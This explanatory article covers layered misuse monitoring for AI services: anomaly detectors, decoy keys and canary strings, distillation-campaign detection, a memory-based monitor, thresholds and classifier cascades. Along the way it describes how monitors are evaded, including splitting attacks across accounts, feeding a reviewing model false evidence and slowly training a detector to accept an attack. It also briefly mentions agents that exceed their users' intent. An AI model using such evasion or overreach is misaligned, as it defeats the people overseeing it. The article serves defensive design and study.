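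The published averages are 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% for the combination, but they include familiar harm. On the seven unforeseen failures alone, the guard model averages 31.3% and the combination 39.2%, which is a useful improvement for additions that need little compute. In another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. However, the gain is uneven. Jailbreaks account for much of it, while the combination missed almost every case of insecure code or dishonest tool use.

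Feng and colleagues explain part of this by looking at individual tokens. Flattery makes many tokens in a response improbable, which raises the average. A false report that a task succeeded may differ from a true one in only a few words, which have little effect on the average over the whole conversation. Insecure code presents a similar problem because a program with a security flaw can look like any other program.

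The opposite error appeared with harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. The same threshold flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations, so a builder who tested only familiar conversations would have expected almost no false alarms.

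Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's sample of normal traffic cut its false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing its average detection rate. The repair is easy once someone notices the problem. But the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the repair also made those look normal to the detector.

A builder can check for both errors before launch with two test sets. The first should contain harmless material that is rare in the training sample, such as minority languages, source code, crash logs, tables and badly scanned documents. The second should contain harmful requests in plain, fluent language. If the detector flags most of the first set and passes most of the second, it has learned to detect unfamiliar formats, and lowering the threshold will only add false alarms.

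### Planted markers

A tripwire can also work without a definition of normal language. The builder plants something that no legitimate user or program should touch, and any contact with it sets off an alarm.

A decoy credential is a password or access key that looks real but opens nothing of value. An operator could leave one among the files that an AI agent can read. Reading it proves little, because an agent asked to summarise a folder may open every file. Trying to log in with it is much stronger evidence that the agent has gone beyond its task or that an intruder controls it. False alarms usually come from legitimate security checks, such as an audit of whether old keys still work.

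*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the same idea to stolen password files. If the system stores 20 passwords for an account and 19 are decoys, a thief who picks one at random triggers the alarm 95% of the time. That figure assumes the thief can't tell them apart. If the real password contains the owner's birthday and the decoys are random letters, the protection largely disappears. Decoy files and keys for AI agents also need to look real, because a capable model may recognise one that doesn't.

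A canary string is a unique piece of text that reveals a leak if it appears somewhere else. A service can put one in its hidden instructions and check every response for it. A random string of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an accidental match is practically impossible. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models, includes such a string in its files. Developers can use it to keep the tests out of training data, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on them.

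These alarms are precise because they cover so little, so the fact that one hasn't gone off is no evidence that everything else is safe. An exact match for the canary string misses a response that reveals the hidden instructions in other words. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poison recipe and an agent that writes insecure code both have no reason to touch a decoy password. Markers suit places where the builder can name an action that should never happen, such as using a particular key or sending a particular file outside the company.

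## Watching patterns across many requests and accounts

Some misuse contains no sign as clear as the use of a decoy password, which nobody has a good reason to enter. For example, a company that wants to copy a rival's model can send it ordinary questions about coding and data analysis, save the answers and train its own model on them. Each request and answer may be harmless on its own, so only a layer that connects the requests can detect the copying.

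In this kind of copying, called distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to other companies covertly distilling its models on an industrial scale without permission, usually through fake accounts. It argues that the copies lack the original's safeguards, though it also has a commercial interest in preventing such copying.

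Fraud can be hard to recognise from a single conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an app studio that advertised its dating service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 Claude-written personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like instructions for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

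### Measurements that connect requests

Suppose one in 200 ordinary requests asks for a fully reasoned solution to a programming problem. One such request is almost no evidence of anything. An account that sends 1,000 requests should send about five of this kind, so an account that sends 900 is very unusual. But if the same customer spreads those 900 requests over 900 accounts, each account looks normal. The monitoring layer then has to link the accounts before it can count their requests together.

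| Measurement | Pattern that suggests misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more answers than the account's owner could read | A business runs its product on the model |
| Timing | Many accounts start and stop together | A class begins the same exercise |
| Similarity between prompts | Thousands of variations on one template | An app adds the same instructions to every customer's question |
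| Payment and network details | Supposedly unrelated accounts share a card or a network address | An office or a university |
| Sequence of tasks | Successive requests match the stages of an attack | A security team tests its own systems |

A phone company's support chatbot would match the volume and similarity rows every day. Neither measurement is strong evidence alone, so the builder has to look for combinations that legitimate customers rarely produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a combination of massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. One example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many legitimate customers write prompts like that, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived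 tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The company also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract the model's reasoning, so its defence is partly content-based. The traffic measurements matter most when the prompts show no sign of such an attempt.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with about 150,000 exchanges, but its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced it through request metadata (information about a request other than its text) that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot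 staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The September report covers seven labs and gives counts for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
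| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection rather than more copying.

A simple limit on each account's volume isn't enough. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is less than many ordinary users send. A limit of 100 a day would have stopped the average Alibaba account but not the average Moonshot one.

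Looking for similar prompts would also have been a poor way to detect the Moonshot operation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding requests from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, and saving at least some of Claude's answers for training. Real people had written those prompts for their own purposes, so the text would look like ordinary traffic. In such a case, detection has to rely mainly on the accounts and the network behind them.

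Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop these networks. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also demand proof of identity, and it now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the answers less useful to copy.

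All these figures come from Anthropic. It attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" but publishes no false-alarm rate for its detectors, and its counts can't include campaigns it missed. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three labs accused in February had publicly responded when it published its article.

### A monitor that compares accounts

The evidence on detection rates is better for cyberattacks that a user splits between accounts, the agent version of the assembled harm that Glukhov and colleagues described. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack to test defences against it. A weaker model was given the overall goal and passed pieces of the work to stronger agents, none of which had the full context. An ordinary monitor that judged each agent's record separately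 caught almost all attacks confined to one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

Their own monitor remembers earlier requests, and works in four steps:

1. A language model gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, using only that conversation.
2. The monitor compares the conversation's embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all users, and either adds it to the nearest cluster or starts a new one.
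3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the *k* highest scores and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. It also requires *k* earlier conversations above a minimum score.
4. If the cluster passes, or if the new request alone is suspicious enough, a second language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

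Suppose the service refuses a single request only if it scores above 0.9, and sends a cluster to the second model if it has three scores of at least 0.4 that total at least 1.5. Requests from three accounts scoring 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 would each pass alone, but their scores total 1.65, so the second model reviews them as a cluster.

Clustering also reduces the computation needed for each search. With a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, the monitor makes 2,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. The second model, which requires more computation, ran so rarely that about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

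Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The ordinary monitor also caught much more than 20% of the attacks by this generous measure.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
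| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the larger scale, the monitor could detect 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor. It caught attacks up to 31% sooner.

That is a real improvement, but the false-alarm rates look too high for a large service. A rate of 1.47% means 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of live queries, about a thirtieth of that rate, though queries and conversations are different units. Harmful conversations are also probably much rarer than one in 100 in real traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of harmless background traffic grew. The attacks were practice exercises in which the solver looks for a hidden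 string, so the results may not apply to distillation, which has no final break-in for the second model to detect.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months attacking it, using 1,159 user identities. They found that an attack could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous old conversations stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to consider several related clusters at once and keep only the strongest evidence. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same attempt after switching accounts. It still failed in 18% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead the second model with false evidence.

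### Keeping the records with the customer

A monitor of this kind needs stored conversations, so it conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider checks prompts and responses and then discards them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want this arrangement because they handle confidential material. Anthropic has kept the results of its safety classifiers even under this arrangement, so it could still count an account's flags, but the count wouldn't reveal an attack made up of 40 unflagged requests.

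Anthropic first resolved the conflict in favour of monitoring. Beginning with Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, and many regulated businesses couldn't use those models. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise in which the customer stores the records and automated systems search them. The public beta opened on 23 November.

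The system keeps encrypted records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian press report, says the records may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. "Zero retention" therefore means Anthropic keeps no copy. Metz's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, notes that the customer must still keep one for 30 days.

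Automated systems check a rolling window of requests for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They also look for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Metz describes Anthropic software that the cloud service runs for occasional 15-minute scans.

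When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" containing the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which receives monitoring metadata but can't read the conversations.

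This largely answers the objection to outsiders reading confidential material, but it makes investigation harder. Exame reports that the customer's staff can't read the encrypted records directly, so an investigator with only transcript identifiers presumably needs the company's separate logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) emphasises that the customer also has to staff the alert queue. On Anthropic's own platform, coverage doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or managed agent sessions.

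The design works better when someone has stolen a company's credentials than when the company itself is the culprit. In the second case, the alert goes to the people responsible, and Anthropic can act only on its own alert and the metadata. Anthropic's September report already lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways state-linked researchers got around its access controls. An attacker using keys stolen from five companies would also leave only part of the evidence in each company's storage.

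OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal about related interactions without exposing their text.

### Delay, surveillance and evasion

A text classifier can stop the first harmful answer, but a monitor that relies on patterns has to let early requests through. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, but the campaign still produced over 13 million exchanges. Stolen keys can also work for a long time because the thief's requests mix with the owner's. The September report describes one group that used a victim's key for about three weeks and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

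Storing records for less time reduces the privacy risk but makes slow misuse easier to hide. Anthropic argues that it needs records for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security notes that the company doesn't justify choosing 30 days or disclose the length of the rolling window. A builder could test the effect of storage length by replaying known misuse campaigns with 7, 14 and 30 days of history and comparing how many the monitor catches.

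Monitoring for patterns also means examining many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. While investigating distillation, the company also found names, email addresses and company data belonging to customers of the Chinese labs, many of whom probably didn't know their requests had reached Claude. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WHDH, that AI companies are making such value judgments "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention policy still applies to individual subscribers, who don't get the enterprise compromise.

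A provider can examine only its own traffic, even if it stores everything. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for different jobs. Zhipu gave up on Fable's cyber abilities after the safeguards degraded its attempts, then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's model because its staff judged their protections weaker. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers, which can help them recognise the same network. Sharing indicators wouldn't have stopped SenseTime from buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, because SenseTime didn't have to send those requests itself.

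## Choosing the threshold

Brown and colleagues' monitor refused 1.47% of harmless conversations when these outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1. Whether a service can accept such a rate depends on how rare misuse is and how serious a wrong refusal is. Anyone building a safety layer needs at least rough estimates of both before setting a threshold.

### How rare harm ruins precision

Suppose that 10 of every million exchanges are harmful. This base rate is only an illustration, and the real one will differ between services and kinds of harm. Bayes' formula gives a layer's precision from the base rate *π*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

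*precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)*

With a detection rate of 95%, the layer catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful exchanges on average.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | about 10 | 49% |

Precision here depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, catching all 10 harmful exchanges would raise precision from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.7%.

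Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. He imagined a small network that produced a million log entries a day, with two break-ins that each affected about ten entries, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and counting each group of ten entries as one event, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

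One officer could perhaps read 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop taking them seriously. He cited studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators would lose faith in an alarm if half its warnings were false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Low precision is less of a problem when the response is mild. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, one in 2,000 harmless exchanges triggers the layer. The user may not notice if the service only runs a slower check. If the service banned every flagged account, it would ban more than 50 innocent people for each offender, assuming one flag per account.

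### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange with a given score is harmful, *C_false* the cost of a false alarm and *C_miss* the cost of a miss. If the layer acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) · *C_false*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* · *C_miss*. Acting is cheaper when

*p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)*

If missing a harmful exchange is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the service should refuse any exchange with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. This threshold can be right even if most of the refused exchanges are harmless.

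The rule concerns exchanges close to the threshold, whereas precision is an average over everything flagged. A few exchanges with very high scores can raise that average to 2% even if those just above the threshold have only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. To check a threshold, reviewers should therefore look at exchanges just above it as well as a sample of everything flagged.

Nobody can accurately estimate how bad a miss would be, especially in biology, where one answer is rarely enough to cause a disaster but could contribute to one. The rule is still useful in reverse. A service that blocks requests with a one-in-100,000 chance of harm treats a miss as at least 99,999 times as bad as a false alarm, and its managers can ask whether they agree with that ratio.

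### What fallback changes

Fallback makes a false alarm less serious, because the user still gets an answer. If fallback reduces *C_false* from 1 to 0.1 in the example above, the rule's threshold drops from 0.1% to about 0.01%, so the service can justify acting on exchanges that are a tenth as likely to be harmful.

But a harmful request also gets an answer, and the weaker model may give some help. If *R* is the cost of that help, the rule becomes

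*p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss − R)*

With *C_false* at 0.1 and *C_miss* at 999, an *R* of 99 hardly changes the threshold. An *R* of 998 raises it to 9%, because the fallback model is then almost as dangerous as the original and rerouting prevents little harm. For example, when Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

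False alarms also disrupt some customers more than others. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the fallback model automatically and the user gets a notice. Developers who call Fable 5 through the Messages API get a refusal with a stated reason by default, according to Anthropic's June system card. They have to opt in to automatic fallback or write their own, so a false alarm can interrupt a program that doesn't handle refusals.

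In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the frequent fallbacks, arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model without its safeguards, so users would have had Opus all the time instead of some of the time. This is convincing for someone whose requests cover many subjects, but a biologist whose requests nearly all fall back to Opus gains very little from the new model.

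Telling users about a fallback also has a drawback, because the notice shows an attacker which wording triggered the classifier. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers about developing frontier language models without telling the user, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It reversed the decision within 48 hours, after strong criticism. It explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms for a while. A spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a similar warning.

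Mowshowitz thinks visible fallbacks would do less damage than hidden ones even if there were ten times as many. If users know that a service may secretly weaken answers, they may suspect it has done so whenever an answer looks odd. Hidden false alarms therefore also harm people whose requests the classifier never flagged.

### Biology in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reasons to think that missing a dangerous request could be very harmful. In its system card, it judged that the underlying model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons. In one exercise, teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans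 that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic calls its deliberate blocking of probably harmless requests a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers was larger than in any previous launch, and the biology classifier had a similar one. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. It estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, which would have hurt every user, including those who never ask about biology.

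A margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. Suppose clearly harmful requests score at least 0.8 and a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, harmful requests that originally scored between 0.8 and 0.9 get through. With a threshold of 0.3, the jailbreak lets through only requests that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.5, most of which are probably harmless.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts correct flags as well as false alarms, and it combines the classifiers for biology, cybersecurity and other areas. A session can contain many exchanges, so the rate per exchange was probably lower.

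The average also doesn't show how strict the biology classifier was. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

The August retraining was more thorough and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Before retraining, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data. It expected the biggest difference for everyday health questions, lab results and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

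### A better classifier or a higher threshold

A service can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the layer then misses more harm. Improving the classifier can reduce false alarms without that loss. The table shows three hypothetical ways to cut a false-alarm rate by 85%.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier and threshold | 98% | 20% |
| Original classifier, higher threshold | 80% | 3% |
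| Retrained classifier, same detection rate | 98% | 3% |
| Original classifier, 85% of flags ignored at random | 15% | 3% |

Engineers compare such settings on an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while a better classifier has a higher curve. Axelsson suggests using random decisions, like those in the last row, as a sanity check. A new setting is not an improvement if it does no better than ignoring some of the old flags at random.

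Anthropic's account of the biology revision suggests that the classifier itself improved, since the company retrained it and describes it as better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use requests. The 85% figure isn't enough to confirm this because it counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. If 90 of every 100 fallbacks before the change were harmless and 10 were harmful, the 15 left after an 85% drop could include all 10 harmful ones or only two.

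Anthropic's only published statement on missed harm was that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and dual-use research. The company gave no miss rate, number of test cases or comparison with the old classifier. Detection rates for both versions on the same harmful test set would have shown whether the change reduced protection.

Retraining can also increase false alarms. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company accepted the extra false alarms to block behaviour it considered mostly routine defensive work.

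### Calibrating on ordinary traffic

The cost rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one, even when it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the builder trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score *s* of 0.9 then means that the odds of harm are 9 to 1, but only in a half-and-half mixture. On live traffic, the base rate changes the odds:

*odds of harm = s / (1 − s) · π / (1 − π)*

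If 10 in every million exchanges are harmful, an exchange with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 99,999 of being harmful, or a probability of about 1 in 11,000. The earlier thresholds of 0.1% for a refusal and 0.01% for a fallback correspond to scores of about 0.99 and 0.91.

This correction assumes that the training examples resemble real exchanges of each kind, and synthetic examples may not. The builder should therefore also run the layer on live traffic without acting on its output, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Since nearly all the traffic is harmless, the 500th-highest score in a million exchanges is roughly the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Measuring much lower rates requires large samples. Even if a layer raises no false alarms on 300,000 harmless exchanges, the builder can only be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%.

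Reviewers can then label exchanges from several score ranges and estimate the probability of harm in each range. They can't estimate misses this way, because a random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average. To measure the detection rate, the builder needs a separate set of harmful test exchanges.

The ordinary traffic has to be varied as well. Axelsson discusses a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but false-alarm rates didn't rise. He suspects the false-alarm rates stayed down because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. Unfamiliar harmless traffic might have caused many more false alarms.

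### Noticing drift

A fixed threshold can become wrong as users find new purposes for the service and attackers change their methods. An update to the guarded model can also shift a probe's scores, as happened in Tsatsos's tests.

The simplest warning sign is a change in the flag rate. If a layer normally flags 500 exchanges per million and flags are independent, the count in any given million will usually fall between about 455 and 545. One person repeating a question can break that assumption, so the builder should also count flagged accounts. Separate counts for each language, subject and product make it easier to find the source of a change. A rise could come from an attack or from thousands of students starting a toxicology course, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to tell which.

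The flag rate can stay steady even when something has changed, because new false alarms can offset newly missed attacks. The builder can check for this by regularly running the same harmful and harmless test exchanges through the layer. The harmless set should include very simple questions like "What is protein?" Fixed tests reveal changes in the layer or the model, but the builder has to add recent attacks to detect changes in what attackers do.

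*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that false alarms deserve as much analysis as correct detections. User reports are a useful source of false alarms to study, and Anthropic lets users report mistaken flags in its apps and appeal blocked API requests. These reports don't help find missed detections, because someone who has obtained a dangerous answer has no reason to report it.

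### Why anomaly scores are harder to calibrate

To convert an anomaly detector's score into a probability of harm, the builder has to know how often harmful exchanges and ordinary exchanges each reach that score.

Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary exchanges exceeds a certain score. If half of all harmful exchanges also exceed it, then at the base rate used above, a flagged exchange has a 4.8% chance of being harmful. If harmful exchanges exceed it only as often as ordinary ones, the chance is still 1 in 100,000, so the flag is useless. The detector's training data are the same in both cases. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability of harm, since harmful prompts were often closer to the centre than ordinary ones in Ganguly and colleagues' tests.

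Every anomaly detector in Axelsson's review had a false-alarm rate at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed, although all those results came from a single earlier study. The best detectors based on known attacks came close to his target. So did two that learned from system calls, the same narrow kind of data that Forrest and colleagues used.

Without an estimate of the probability of harm, the builder can set the threshold so that reviewers or a second classifier can handle the number of alarms. This limits the workload but doesn't take into account how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

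Drift is also harder to correct. Adding new harmless traffic to the detector's sample can reduce false alarms, as it did with Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations. Axelsson warns that an attacker can exploit this by gradually training the detector to treat the attack as ordinary behaviour. The builder can reduce that risk by reviewing new traffic before adding it and keeping an older, trusted sample for comparison.

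## Combining cheap and expensive layers

A false alarm does the least damage when it only triggers another check, so a service can run a cheap layer on all traffic and have it send suspicious exchanges to a more accurate, more expensive layer instead of refusing them. Engineers call this a cascade. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones, which searched photographs for faces by ruling out most of each image with quick tests.

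The first layer of a cascade can tolerate far more false alarms than a layer that refuses requests, because it sends the exchanges it flags to a second layer. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first layer escalated about 10% of traffic. The second layer cleared all but about one in 280 of those exchanges, so the service refused 0.036% of traffic, or 360 exchanges per million.

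### What each layer costs

Let *c₁* and *c₂* be the costs of checking one exchange with the first and second layer, and let *e* be the share of traffic that the first layer escalates. The average cost per exchange is

*c₁ + e · c₂*

Both layers in this cascade were text classifiers, and the first cost about a third as much to run as the second. If running the second layer on all the traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.43, less than half as much. The first layer accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost because it reads all the traffic, while the second reads only a tenth of it.

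Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a probe, whose cost is close to zero.

| First layer | Cost of first layer | Share escalated | Cost of second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Text classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe, same escalation rate | about 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probe, escalation rate on live traffic | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | 0.055 |

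The last total is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the roughly 8-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report for the change.

Halving the escalation rate from 10% to 5% would cut the total cost by only 12% if the first layer is a text classifier, but by half if it is a probe, because the second layer then accounts for nearly all the cost. A builder who wants to save money will therefore be tempted to raise the probe's threshold.

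Compute savings can also be larger on a test set than in deployment. On a collection of exchanges about weapons, a cascade with a probe stopped more attacks than the second-layer classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The probe must have sent only about 1% of the work to the classifier. At the live escalation rate of 5.5%, the cascade would use about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything.

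### Misses that no later layer can correct

If the first layer passes a harmful exchange, the second never receives it. Let *d₁* be the detection rate of the first layer and *d₂* the share of escalated harmful exchanges that the second layer catches. The detection rate of the cascade is

*d₁ · d₂*

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first layer escalates 95% of them, and the second catches 98% of what it receives. The cascade catches 931. Of the 69 that get through, 50 never reached the second layer, so even a perfect second layer would raise the total only to 950. If the first layer escalated 99% instead and the second stayed the same, the total would rise to about 970.

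A builder has to test the whole cascade, because the second layer's results alone would leave out harmful exchanges the first layer failed to escalate, and so would look too good. The test needs known attacks, because a random sample of unescalated traffic would contain too few harmful exchanges to reveal these misses.

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their first text classifier so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier internal tests. This is sensible, but it only shows that the threshold is low enough to catch attacks like the recorded ones.

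### Layers that make different mistakes

Suppose two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If they miss the same 100, using both catches no more than using one. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 attacks get past both. Real layers usually fall in between, and a builder wants a pair whose mistakes overlap as little as possible.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between layers indirectly with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two layers rank the same exchanges. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The probe's ranking correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. But a correlation over all jailbreak attempts includes many that both layers catch easily, so it doesn't directly measure how often they miss the same attack.

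Adding the probe to a text classifier stopped more attacks than adding a second text classifier did, and it used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This effect is probably small for the probe, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

Google's tests show more directly how the mistakes of probes and language models differ. Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed only 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. The probe also raised false alarms on 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 19.7% for Flash.

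### Turning two scores into one decision

In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe helps make the decision after it has escalated an exchange. The system adds the two layers' logits with fixed weights:

*z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier*

In an example with invented numbers, the service escalates an exchange if the probe's logit is above −2 and blocks it if the combined logit is above 0.

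| Probe | Classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1.3 | Block |
| 1 | −4 | −1.25 | Pass |
| −1 | 3 | 0.8 | Block |
| −3 | 6 | not computed | Pass |

In the first row, the probe's high score outweighs the classifier's low one. In the second, the classifier clears a false alarm, and in the third it catches an attack for which the probe's score was inconclusive. The last exchange would have had a combined logit of 1.05, enough to block it, but the probe's score was too low for the classifier to run. The classifier can therefore make up for the probe's weaknesses only if the escalation threshold is low.

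The probe's slightly higher weight doesn't necessarily give it more influence. If the classifier's logits usually range from −10 to 10 and the probe's from −3 to 3, the classifier will decide most cases. A builder who retrains either layer should therefore recheck the weights.

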